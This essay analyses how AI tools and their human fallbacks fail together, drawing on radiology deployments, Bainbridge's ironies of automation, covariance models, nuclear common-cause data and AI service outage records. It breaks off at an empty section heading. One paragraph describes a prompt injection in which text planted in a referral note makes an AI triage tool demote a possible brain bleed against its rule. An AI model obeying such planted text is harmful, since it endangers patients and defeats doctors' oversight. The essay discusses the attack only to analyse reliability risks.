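# Correlated failure of AI tools and their human fallback

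## Human fallback and the question of timing

A human fallback is the people, procedures and non-AI equipment that can carry on a task when an AI tool stops working or its users can no longer trust it. The Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding document that is now archived, held that Americans deserve a "human fallback system" for when an automated system fails or causes harm. It called for the fallback to be staffed by trained operators, and for immediate help where time is short. In one of its examples, a building manager comes to open a door when the electronic card reader fails.

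The manager is a good fallback partly because a broken card reader doesn't affect the manager. But suppose a burst pipe has shorted out the reader, and the manager is in the basement mopping up while people wait at the door. The arrangement may still look dependable over a year, because most card-reader faults happen on quiet days. Organisations that hand work to AI and name their staff as the backup face the same problem, with more at stake. How good that backup is depends on when the tool fails as well as how often, and on what condition the staff are in by then.

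### Fallback, oversight and the off switch

People often confuse human fallback, in which a person has to produce the output when the system is unavailable, with human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. These activities all require a running system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes two positions an overseer can hold. At a "gate", nothing comes out of the process until the person acts. At a "switch", output goes out by default and the person can step in to change it. In either position, the overseer has nothing to act on if the system is unavailable.

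The difference between checking work and doing it is easy to miss because the same employee often does both. A doctor checking a drafted report needs to spot what is wrong with it, but one starting from a blank page needs to find everything and takes longer. A hospital can therefore have plenty of staff to check drafted reports but far too few to write them all from scratch.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of AI in regulated firms, Jonathan Shelby (2026) complains that firms routinely cite human oversight as their answer to AI failure. He accepts this answer only if the manual process has staff who can still work without the AI and who practice doing so often enough. Where a firm has let the manual process deteriorate, he calls the fallback "fictional", regardless of what is written in the risk register. Human oversight also has problems while the AI is working. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*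 (2026) cites Green, who surveyed 41 government policies requiring human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight those policies require.

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to let overseers halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The article doesn't specify who does the work afterwards. That hardly matters for some machines, such as a lift, which can stop for an hour or two without harming anyone, but an emergency department needs someone to take over the software's work because patients keep arriving.

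### An emergency department that leans on AI

A hospital emergency department might send every X-ray and CT scan to an AI tool that sorts them by urgency and drafts a report on each for a doctor to sign. If the tool fails, the doctors on shift sort and read the scans themselves, using the telephone, a whiteboard and a plain image viewer. The doctors and this equipment are the human fallback. Each scan that someone must read correctly and soon is a *demand*, meaning an occasion when the task must be done and a failure would cause harm.

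The hospital is imaginary but plausible. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes a system, used across 12 hospitals, that drafts a report before the radiologist opens the image. The news item *AI Can Boost Radiologists' Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* says radiologists finished X-ray reports almost 16 percent more efficiently on average with the AI. That figure comes from nearly 24,000 reports over five months of 2024, half of them made with the AI. Sorting scans can save far more time than drafting reports. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviews one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. A hospital might lose measured gains like these when such a tool becomes unavailable.

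The imaginary department is somewhat ahead of common practice. Sorting tools are established products, and US regulators cleared another in November 2026, for scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). Drafting tools are less established. One product that writes full reports straight from the images was still investigational that same month, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Radiologists disagree about whether AI should read scans unsupervised. In an informal poll at the 2025 congress of the RSNA, the North American radiology society, 68.4 percent of respondents thought AI was not yet good enough to interpret chest X-rays with full autonomy. Yet Delve's opinion piece *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need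 to act* points out that one product, ChestLink, already has clearance to report normal chest X-rays with no human in the loop.

The tool in this department can fail the doctors in more than one way. In an *outage*, it stops responding. The list freezes or the screen shows an error, and everyone knows within minutes that they have to work without the tool.

*Silent degradation* is harder to deal with because the tool keeps answering on time and in the usual format while its answers get worse. Bleeds slip down the list, but the drafts read as smoothly as ever. Shelby's own example is a credit-scoring model whose lender moves into a new group of customers. Every application still gets a score, but the scores become steadily less accurate. A monitor that checks only whether the service responds will not detect the problem.

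The lender's new customers are an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is now used. At the hospital, the shift could come from a new scanner, an unfamiliar infection, or a sudden influx of injured children when the tool was tested mostly on adults. Shift in a model's inputs often accompanies degradation in its outputs, but either can occur alone. A model may work well with a new scanner, and it may get worse without any shift, for example because the supplier has changed the underlying model without telling anyone.

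A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose the tool has a rule against moving a possible bleed off the urgent list without a doctor's approval. An attacker could add a sentence to the referral note sent with the scan that gets the model to move it anyway. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the attacker's text is inside material the model normally processes. To the doctors it looks like silent degradation, but the attacker chooses when it happens.

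A *crisis* is a period in which demands are unusually numerous or difficult, or have unusually serious consequences if they are not met. A motorway pile-up brings many scans at once, while a new disease may bring only a few that nobody knows how to read. By this definition, a department can be in crisis even when its AI tool is working flawlessly. Human reading already slows down at such times. The introduction to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that delays are more common on night shifts, when patient flow is high, or when few staff are available.

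### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on process plants and flight decks, makes the classic case against relying on people as the backup. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Much of that remaining work involves abnormal conditions. In a hospital, the tool would handle sprained wrists and textbook bleeds, while doctors would handle the scans that fit no pattern, plus every scan when the tool is down.

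Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to handle those abnormal cases. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may in effect be inexperienced. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing what happens, which is why she doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience. Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a picture of what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over starts without that picture and must act on minimal information until there has been time to check and think.

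When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and ordinary actions may not control it. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Bainbridge doubted that asking people to watch the machine would solve the problem. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do the watching, and someone must then notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend can no longer be corrected. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", in effect preferring an outage to silent degradation. She favoured automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap. The harder cases were processes that someone has to stabilise instead, such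 as an aircraft in flight, and an emergency department is closer to these.

She suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. She also remarked that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, might need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by studies of its individual parts, such as vigilance and the control of a process by novices. No experiment tested the argument as a whole, and reading a scan is not much like stabilizing a chemical reactor. Still, the argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the argument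 to AI agents.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of part of this problem, in which an organisation checks work for errors with the help of an automatic checker. A better checker makes human skill worth less from day to day, so the organisation pays for less practice. In a numerical illustration with invented figures, the best checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. When it first fails, the organisation that relied on it catches 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because, by their accounting, it is cheaper.

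One part of Bainbridge's argument does not automatically apply to AI services. In the plants she described, operators took over because the process had gone wrong, so takeovers coincided with trouble almost by definition. An AI service in a distant data centre can fail for reasons unrelated to the patients in the waiting room, so whether its failures coincide with difficult nights is an empirical question.

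### How a failure and a crisis come to coincide

An AI tool and its human fallback can fail at the same time in four ways. One is that the crisis itself breaks the tool. A pile-up sends in more scans in an hour than the software can process, or a new infection produces a pattern absent from the training data and the tool ranks those patients low. *Getting the right human-machine mix* (Collins, 2017) quotes the design writer Don Norman's observation that automation tends to stop working when the task becomes too complex, which is precisely when people need it most. Norman was generalising from experience, and his observation probably fits an autopilot better than a modern AI model, which will often return an answer even when a case is far beyond what it can handle.

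A tool's failure can also cause the crisis. If a tool that reads scans stops at ten in the morning on an ordinary day, unread scans pile up, and by noon a department that was coping no longer is. Collins gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after faulty airspeed readings caused the autopilot to disconnect, leaving the pilots to fly an otherwise sound aircraft. Shared suppliers widen the effect because, as Shelby points out, a fault in a widely used model affects every firm that depends on it at the same time. If all the hospitals in a city rent the same tool, an outage leaves no unaffected hospital there to take patients.

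A third cause can also produce both. A heat wave can fill the beds with elderly patients and knock out the cooling at the data centre, though neither causes the other. A ransomware attack on the hospital may disable the tool and delay treatment on every ward. If it also locks the patient records and telephones that doctors need to work by hand, the tool and its fallback fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

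The remaining possibility is chance. Tools occasionally fail and departments occasionally have terrible nights, so given enough hospitals and enough years, some failures will happen on those nights. People also remember these coincidences and forget the outage at 4 a.m. on a Sunday that delayed two patients with wrist injuries. A handful of alarming stories is therefore weak evidence of any deeper connection.

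An incident log may record all four cases as "tool down, department overwhelmed", but the remedies differ. Spare computing capacity and tests on unusual scans help when crises cause tools to fail. A second data centre in a cooler place helps against the heat wave but not against the strange infection. When a failure and a crisis coincide by chance, a hospital can only make failures rarer or shorter. If chance were the only cause, the tool would fail at its ordinary rate during crises.

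### Three premises

The case against trusting a human fallback can now be put as an argument with three premises:

1. AI tools fail more often in crises than at other times.
2. People who rely on AI tools lose the ability to take over from them.
3. Taking over is itself harder in a crisis.

If all three premises hold, the human fallback is weakest when it matters most, and its record on ordinary days makes it look more reliable than it is. But each premise could be true or false regardless of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

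If nearly all the hospital's outages come from botched software updates on quiet weekdays, its doctors have time to work slowly and a colleague to ask, even if they are badly out of practice and the second premise is true of them. If the tool instead fails in every pile-up, but each doctor works one shift a week without it, the first premise holds and the second may well be false.

The second premise also treats two different losses as one. A senior doctor may forget how to read a scan unaided, while a junior doctor may never have learned. Gan and Gan distinguish lost competence from two other problems: an expert who has not been following the current situation, and a reviewer who defers to the aid. A doctor with good skills can still sign a bad draft because it looks like the good ones.

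The third premise does not depend on AI. A department without an AI tool will also read its scans late on the night of a pile-up. The premise could also be false in some places, because in a declared emergency a hospital can call in off-duty staff and postpone routine operations, and for some hours it may have more doctors per scan than on a normal day. How much the three premises together lower the value of a fallback depends on how often the tool and the doctors fail on the same patient, which is called a *joint failure*. Multiplying their average failure rates will not in general give the rate of joint failure.

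## How to calculate the chance that both fail

The standard way to estimate how often two safeguards fail together is to multiply their failure rates. If an AI tool misreads one scan in 50 and the doctors behind it misread one in 8, the product rule gives one scan in 400 on which both fail. By this arithmetic, even a mediocre backup is worth having, since these doctors would cut the number of uncaught failures by a factor of eight.

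The product rule holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the doctors are no more likely to fail on the scans the tool got wrong than on any others. Often they are more likely to fail on those scans. A patient who can't lie still produces a blurred scan, which is harder for both software and people to read, and a night with 40 casualties may also strain both. The tool and the doctors then tend to fail on the same scans, so the product underestimates the chance that both fail.

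Two safeguards may not fail independently, even if they have different makers and no contact with each other. Software engineers assumed independence in such cases, and two of them tested the assumption in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Its advocates expected a large gain in reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with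 each other, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program they trusted.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, including six that never failed. If programs this reliable failed independently, eight of them would almost never fail on the same input in a million tries, but on some inputs eight did. Overall, there were many more shared failures than independence would produce. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

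Advocates of the method objected that other experiments, with stricter development practice, had not found the same thing. They may be right about those experiments, but in that case keeping the programmers apart does not guarantee independence, and a team has to achieve it and then check it.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, used a function they called the intensity of coincident errors to describe programmers' tendency to introduce faults. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, credits them with the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity and identifies the key idea as variation in the "difficulty" of demands, or inputs. Programmers make far more mistakes on hard inputs than on easy ones, so their programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs even if no programmer influences another.

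### The covariance formula

The same idea works for a doctor and an AI tool. Let x be a demand, meaning a scan and the circumstances in which someone reads it, such as how busy the department is. Let a(x) be the probability that the tool fails on x, and h(x) the probability that the doctor fails on x. Each is a *difficulty function*, which gives a layer's probability of failure for each kind of demand.

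Suppose that, for any one demand, nothing links the two failures except the demand itself. Then the product rule is correct for that demand:

P(both fail on x) = a(x) × h(x)

The overall rate of joint failure is the average of this product over all demands, weighting each kind by how often it comes up. With E standing for that average,

P(both fail) = E[a(x)h(x)]

The ordinary product rule uses E[a] × E[h], which multiplies the two averages instead of averaging the products. The gap between the two is the definition of the covariance of a and h, so

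P(both fail) = E[a]E[h] + Cov(a, h)

If the demands that are hard for the tool also tend to be hard for the doctors, the covariance is positive and both fail together more often than the product rule predicts. The covariance is negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly, and zero if there is no tendency either way.

Eckhardt and Lee's model is the special case in which both layers have the same difficulty function. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, which can't be negative and is zero only when every demand is equally hard. So programs that different people write in the same way will, on average, fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts. Identical copies fail together even more often. In the 2023 UK air traffic failure, the backup computer stopped on the same flight plan as the main one.

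Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the paper shows that this diversity lowers the chance of several versions failing at once. A doctor and a neural network use very different methods, which is a reason for some optimism about human fallback.

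*A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, the NASA version of Eckhardt and Lee's paper, also assumes a "stationary" series of inputs, meaning that the mix of easy and hard inputs stays the same over time. A crisis changes that mix. The formula still works, but anyone using it has to state which period the averages cover, because a joint failure rate for the whole year will be much too low for the night of a pile-up.

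### An example with ordinary and crisis scans

All figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 95 percent of an emergency department's scans arrive in ordinary conditions and 5 percent in crises.

| Conditions | Share of scans | AI tool fails | Doctors fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Crisis | 5% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| All scans | 100% | 1.95% | 12% | 0.595% |

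The product of the two averages is 1.95% × 12%, or about 0.23%. The true joint rate is 0.595%, about 2.5 times higher. In 100,000 scans, a manager using the product rule would expect 234 joint failures, but the actual number would be 595. Crises would account for 500 of these, or 84% of the joint failures, though only 5% of scans happen in crises. Weighting each failure by the harm it does would probably raise the crisis share further.

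With only two kinds of demand the covariance has a simple form. It is the share of crisis scans, times the share of ordinary scans, times the amount by which the tool gets worse in crises, times the amount by which the doctors get worse:

0.05 × 0.95 × 0.19 × 0.40 = 0.00361, or 0.361%

Adding this to the product of the averages, 0.234 percent, gives the 0.595 percent in the table.

Because the last two terms multiply each other, the covariance is zero if either of them is zero. Even if the tool fails 20 times as often in crises, the product rule is still right if the doctors read as well then as at any other time. So joint failures don't exceed the product if only the tool or only the doctors get worse in crises. If the doctors lose skill and their failure rate rises by the same number of percentage points in all conditions, the covariance doesn't change, and the joint rate rises only because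 the doctors' average failure rate is higher.

A hospital that tests its doctors on a random sample of the year's scans would underestimate how often they fail when the tool does. In the table, the doctors fail on 12 percent of all scans, which is the rate this test would measure, but on 30.5 percent of the scans that the tool gets wrong (595 of 1,950).

### If the two are linked within each class

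The 10 percent rate of joint failure in a crisis is 20% × 50%. Multiplying the rates assumes that, among crisis scans, the tool's failures are independent of the doctors' failures. The averages in the table don't guarantee that. If the doctors failed on every scan the tool got wrong, in crises and outside them, the overall joint failure rate would be 1.95 percent, more than eight times the product of the two average failure rates. If they never failed on those scans, it would be zero. The tool and the doctors would have the same average failure rates in both cases.

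The assumption can be wrong if the classes are too coarse. Suppose half of the crisis scans are fairly clear, and the tool fails on 5 percent of them and the doctors on 20 percent. On the other half, the tool fails on 35 percent and the doctors on 80 percent. Their average failure rates within the crisis are still 20 and 50 percent, but they now fail together on 14.5 percent of crisis scans, and the joint rate over the year rises from 0.595 to 0.82 percent. Splitting the classes more finely fixes this error, as long as someone knows which split to make.

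Finer classes won't help if one failure contributes to the other. A doctor who reads a fluent draft reporting no bleed may stop looking for one. An outage may also affect both the tool and the doctors if they depend on the same network. In both cases, the formula must use the doctors' failure rate on demands where the tool has failed, instead of h(x).

### A reader and a computer looking at mammograms

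*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) works through these problems for breast screening. A computer marks features on an X-ray that might indicate cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The analysis covers only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

They began with a model in which the computer and the reader search the film separately. The search fails only if both miss the relevant feature, and the covariance formula gives the probability of that. The reader then classifies whatever either of them has found, and can still classify it wrongly. They did not trust this model, because readers may not search and classify in separate steps, and a reader might judge a feature differently because the computer marked it. They also doubted that estimating the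 covariance would be feasible.

Their replacement makes no assumption about how the computer affects the reader. It uses one failure rate for readers when the computer has marked the right features and another for when it has not:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails, given computer right) × P(computer right) + P(reader fails, given computer wrong) × P(computer wrong)

They calculated this separately for easy and difficult cases, using made-up parameters whose orders of magnitude they considered realistic. On easy cases, the computer failed 7 percent of the time, and the reader failed 14 percent of the time after a correct output and 18 percent after a wrong one. On difficult cases, the computer failed 41 percent of the time, and the reader failed 40 percent of the time after a correct output and 90 percent after a wrong one. If 90 percent of cases in the field are easy, readers would miss 18.9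 percent of cancers overall.

Strigini and colleagues asked which improvement to the computer would help most. Easy cases make up nine in ten patients, but cutting the computer's failures on them by a factor of ten lowered the overall miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 percent. The same improvement on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1 percent. On easy cases the reader does nearly as well without the right marks, so better marks change little. They also pointed out that even a perfect computer would not prevent the failures that readers make after seeing a correct output.

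Their parameters also show how far off the product rule would be. In the field, the computer fails on 10.4 percent of cancers and the reader on 18.9 percent, so the product rule gives a 1.97 percent chance that both fail. Treating the two as independent within the easy and difficult classes gives 3.4 percent. The full model gives 4.8 percent, about two and a half times the product. Roughly half of the excess comes from the mix of easy and difficult cases, and the rest from readers doing worse after a wrong computer output than after a right one within the same class.

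That second half is hard to interpret. Readers may be making errors because they follow the computer, or each class may contain a subgroup of harder cases that both get wrong. Strigini and colleagues noted that only a more detailed analysis of trial data could distinguish these explanations, and that the necessary trials might not be feasible. The difference matters to a hospital because hiding the computer's output from the reader would help with the first problem but not the second.

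Their model describes a reader who has the computer's output, so it is a model of human oversight. It fits silent degradation, where the tool keeps answering, but it does not give the reader's failure rate in an outage. As they observed, we can't assume that a reader with wrong advice performs the same as one with no advice. A hospital therefore needs two versions of h(x), one for doctors working from a bad draft and one for doctors working without a draft.

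### When human and machine find different cases hard

A negative covariance makes the fallback better than the product rule predicts. In another illustrative case, half the scans are routine and half show rare conditions. The tool fails on 1 percent of the routine scans and 9 percent of the rare ones. Tired doctors fail on 9 percent of the routine scans, through inattention, but on only 1 percent of the rare ones, which make them more alert. Each layer fails on 5 percent of scans overall, so the product rule predicts a joint failure rate of 0.25 percent. The actual rate is 0.09 percent for each kind of scan, and therefore overall.

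Littlewood and Strigini (2000) wrote in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* that, ideally, each of two programs would be less likely to fail on the demands where the other is more likely to fail. In theory, two worse programs can be more reliable as a pair than two better ones if their weaknesses differ enough, but Littlewood and Strigini thought a project team was unlikely to recognise such a case in practice. Strigini and colleagues made the same point about mammograms, writing that a computer that was especially good at the cancers readers find most difficult could be very useful even if it was much worse at most others.

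*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. Junior doctors who learn to read scans from the AI tool's drafts might similarly come to share its blind spots, although this is conjecture.

Different blind spots may help little in a crisis, because doctors with too many scans get worse at every kind, including the kinds at which they normally beat the tool. In the 95/5 example, even if the doctors caught every scan the tool missed in ordinary conditions, the joint failure rate would still be 0.5 percent, all of it from crises. That is more than double the product of the averages. If joint failures in ordinary conditions instead stayed at their original rate, joint failures in crises would have to fall from 10 percent of scans to 2.8 percent to bring the overall joint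 rate down to that product.

### Measuring the overlap

A hospital can measure the overlap by having the tool and the doctors read the same scans, establishing the right answers, and counting the scans that both got wrong. Separate accuracy figures for the tool and the doctors can't replace this count, because the same two figures are compatible with anything from no shared failures to complete overlap. The doctors have to read the scans without seeing the tool's output. Otherwise the count would include both scans that are hard for each of them and scans on which the tool misled the doctor.

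The count also has to cover the right mix of scans. Less than 1 percent of a screened population has cancer, but the mammography trial that prompted Strigini and colleagues' analysis used a far higher proportion to keep the trial reasonably short. One of the main uses of their formula is to reweight the rates for each class of case to match the field. But they warned that readers may behave differently when cancer is much more or less common, and reweighting doesn't correct for that.

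Estimating the joint failure rate also requires many scans. In the 95/5 example, a study of 1,000 representative scans would contain about six joint failures, five of them among the 50 crisis scans. A study in which doctors read old crisis scans in a quiet room would capture the difficulty of the images but not the workload, so it could find little or no covariance even if the AI and the doctors often fail together during a real crisis.

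The chance that both fail is harder to measure in safer systems, because there are fewer failures to count. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that at extremely low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

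### Beta and alpha factors

Nuclear engineers have to estimate joint failures without knowing the difficulty functions of their pumps and generators. They work from records of past failures. In the *beta-factor* model, β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twin. If each of two identical components fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

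The squared term applies the product rule to independent failures. It adds little to the total when the equipment is reliable. With illustrative values of Q = 0.001 and β = 0.01, shared causes contribute about ten times as much as independent failures.

The *alpha-factor* model extends this to larger groups. In a group of m similar components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of them fail from the same cause:

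αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of events in which k components failed. For a pair, α₂ is the share of failure events in which both components failed.

Emergency diesel generators are a good test because a nuclear plant's safety may depend on them when it loses grid power. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) used US plant records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate α₂ for a pair of generators. Their estimates were 0.83 percent for failures to start, 0.56 percent for failures to take up load and run, and 1.38 percent for failures to keep running. They give the same values for β.

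These estimates are based on limited measured data. The records for failure to start contain about 153 independent failures and one common-cause event. The 90 percent range is about 0.1 to 2.2 percent, and the central estimate draws partly on experience with other equipment.

Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, turned such factors into probabilities. He took 2.22 failures to start per 1,000 demands as representative of a generator. At that rate, the product rule gives about 5 joint failures per million demands, whereas common causes alone account for an estimated 19. Adding the failures that coincide by chance brings the total to about 24. The estimate also depends on how plants test their generators, which was Degonish's main concern. His estimates of α₂ for failure to start ranged from 0.57 to 1.45 percent, depending on whether he assumed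 that plants test both generators at once or one at a time.

Newer estimates for this equipment tend to be lower. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting the calculation from the record of similar equipment instead of the record of all equipment. For a set of component types that includes generators, this lowers the factors by 10 to 70 percent. The paper also reports that common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves less data to estimate from.

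### Dependence between human errors

Methods for estimating human error handle the same problem by adjusting the failure rate of the second person, or of the same person on a second task. The best known is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published as a handbook for nuclear plants in 1983. An analyst starts with k, the probability of failing at the later task if it were independent of the earlier one. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how close the tasks are in time and space. Each level has a formula that converts k into the probability of failing at the later task once the earlier one has failed.

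The last column applies the formulas to the doctors in the 95/5 example, with k = 12 percent.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Doctors fail after the tool fails (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 12% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 16.4% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 24.6% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 56% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

For moderate dependence, the calculation is (1 + 6 × 0.12) / 7 = 0.246. Multiplying this by the tool's failure rate of 1.95 percent gives a joint failure rate of 0.48 percent, which is about twice the product rule's 0.23 percent but still below the true 0.595 percent.

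Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, noted that all five formulas have the same form. Each one is a weighted average of k and certain failure:

P(later task fails, given that the earlier one failed) = d + (1 − d)k

The weight d is 0 for zero dependence, 5 percent for low, 14.3 percent for moderate, 50 percent for high and 100 percent for complete. In the 95/5 example, the doctors fail on 30.5 percent of the scans that the tool gets wrong, which corresponds to d = 21 percent, between moderate and high. The choice of level matters more when people are reliable. When k is 0.1 percent, even low dependence raises the chance of failure to 5.1 percent, about 50 times as high.

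The weights have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate them, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they got values of d from 20 to 100 percent, all above the THERP value for moderate dependence.

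That may overstate the real dependence by a lot. Each estimate used only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two joint failures. Every pair they listed had at least one joint failure, so pairs that never failed together could not lower the range. They also had to assume a value for k. They call the work preliminary, and it is better evidence that the weights vary than for any particular weight.

### Can nuclear figures be used for people and AI?

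The alpha factors can't be used directly for an AI model with a doctor as its backup. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the alpha-factor model assumes that all the components in a group are equally reliable. Analysts should therefore generally leave a backup generator of a markedly different type out of the group. A doctor and an AI model differ far more than two makes of diesel engine. A second AI model as the backup would fit the assumption better, to the extent that models share errors.

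The failure rates are also too far apart. In the 95/5 example, 1.7 percent of all failure events would be joint ones even if the tool and the doctors failed independently. That is already twice the diesel figure of 0.83 percent for failures to start. For layers that each fail this often, the diesel factor would give too low an estimate of the chance that both fail.

Different types of equipment can still share causes of failure, so leaving them out of the calculation also has a risk. The NRC cites a 1998 event in which an electric pump and a steam-driven pump at the same plant failed because of packing they had in common. It accepts that treating different types of generator as unrelated underestimates the risk, since they may share an environment or maintenance practices.

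THERP is a closer fit because it deals with people and allows the two failure rates to differ. But its dependence levels describe how one human failure affects a later human action. Applying them to a doctor who takes over from software is an analogy, and the weights were already guesses. An analyst could reasonably run the calculation at the moderate and high levels to see whether a decision changes, and should label the results as assumptions.

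The record-keeping transfers to hospitals better than the numbers do. A hospital can log each failure of the tool with its cause, and note whether the doctors also failed on the same scans. The cause matters because it changes the estimate. In Ma and colleagues' analysis, the starting estimates for failures with environmental causes, such as fire, extreme temperatures and acts of nature, are two to three times the general ones. The NRC also cites a standard by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society that has a usable checklist of things that link components. It covers service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. In the emergency department, service conditions and environment would include the power supply, the hospital network and the number of patients in the waiting room.

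## Outages: whether AI services go down during crises

The first premise of the case against human fallback is that AI tools fail more often in crises than at other times. This is easiest to check for outages, because users notice them and providers usually log when they begin and end. The best public logs cover the large language-model services, such as ChatGPT and Claude, on which many organisations build their own tools.

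### How often the main services fail

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of outages at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026, using status pages, post-mortems and outage trackers. For Anthropic, which makes Claude, it lists 303 disruptions to developers' services that lasted between an hour and a day, totalling 838 hours. A new disruption began about every two days, and some part of the service was disrupted for roughly 5 percent of the period. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 175 such disruptions totalling 887 hours, and xAI, which makes Grok, had 61 totalling 234 hours.

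The companies' own figures look far better. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected them in September 2026. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available 99.64 percent of the time over the previous 90 days, which works out to about 8 hours of downtime. Anthropic reported 99.4 percent for claude.ai, or about 13 hours.

The two sets of figures cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from how they define downtime. Wu counts the full length of a disruption even if it affected only some models. The status pages average over all models and customers, as OpenAI warns on its page. OpenAI also counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute, according to *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025). A hospital tool that calls one particular model goes down whenever that model does, regardless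 of the average across models.

Most outages are short. In status records up to August 2024, Chu and colleagues found a median time to resolution of 1.3 hours for ChatGPT and 0.9 hours for Claude. The means were over three hours because a few incidents lasted much longer. More than 90 percent ended within ten hours, but 6 percent of OpenAI's and nearly 8 percent of Anthropic's lasted more than a day. The pattern seems to have persisted. For January 2026, IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) gives Anthropic a typical resolution time of 30 to 60 minutes and an average of 221 minutes. A human fallback therefore usually has to last an hour or two, but occasionally several shifts.

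Days of heavy disruption became more common as use of AI services grew. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes an analysis of Downdetector, a website where users report problems, that found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted if a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so the rise came largely from one company's service.

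### What causes the failures

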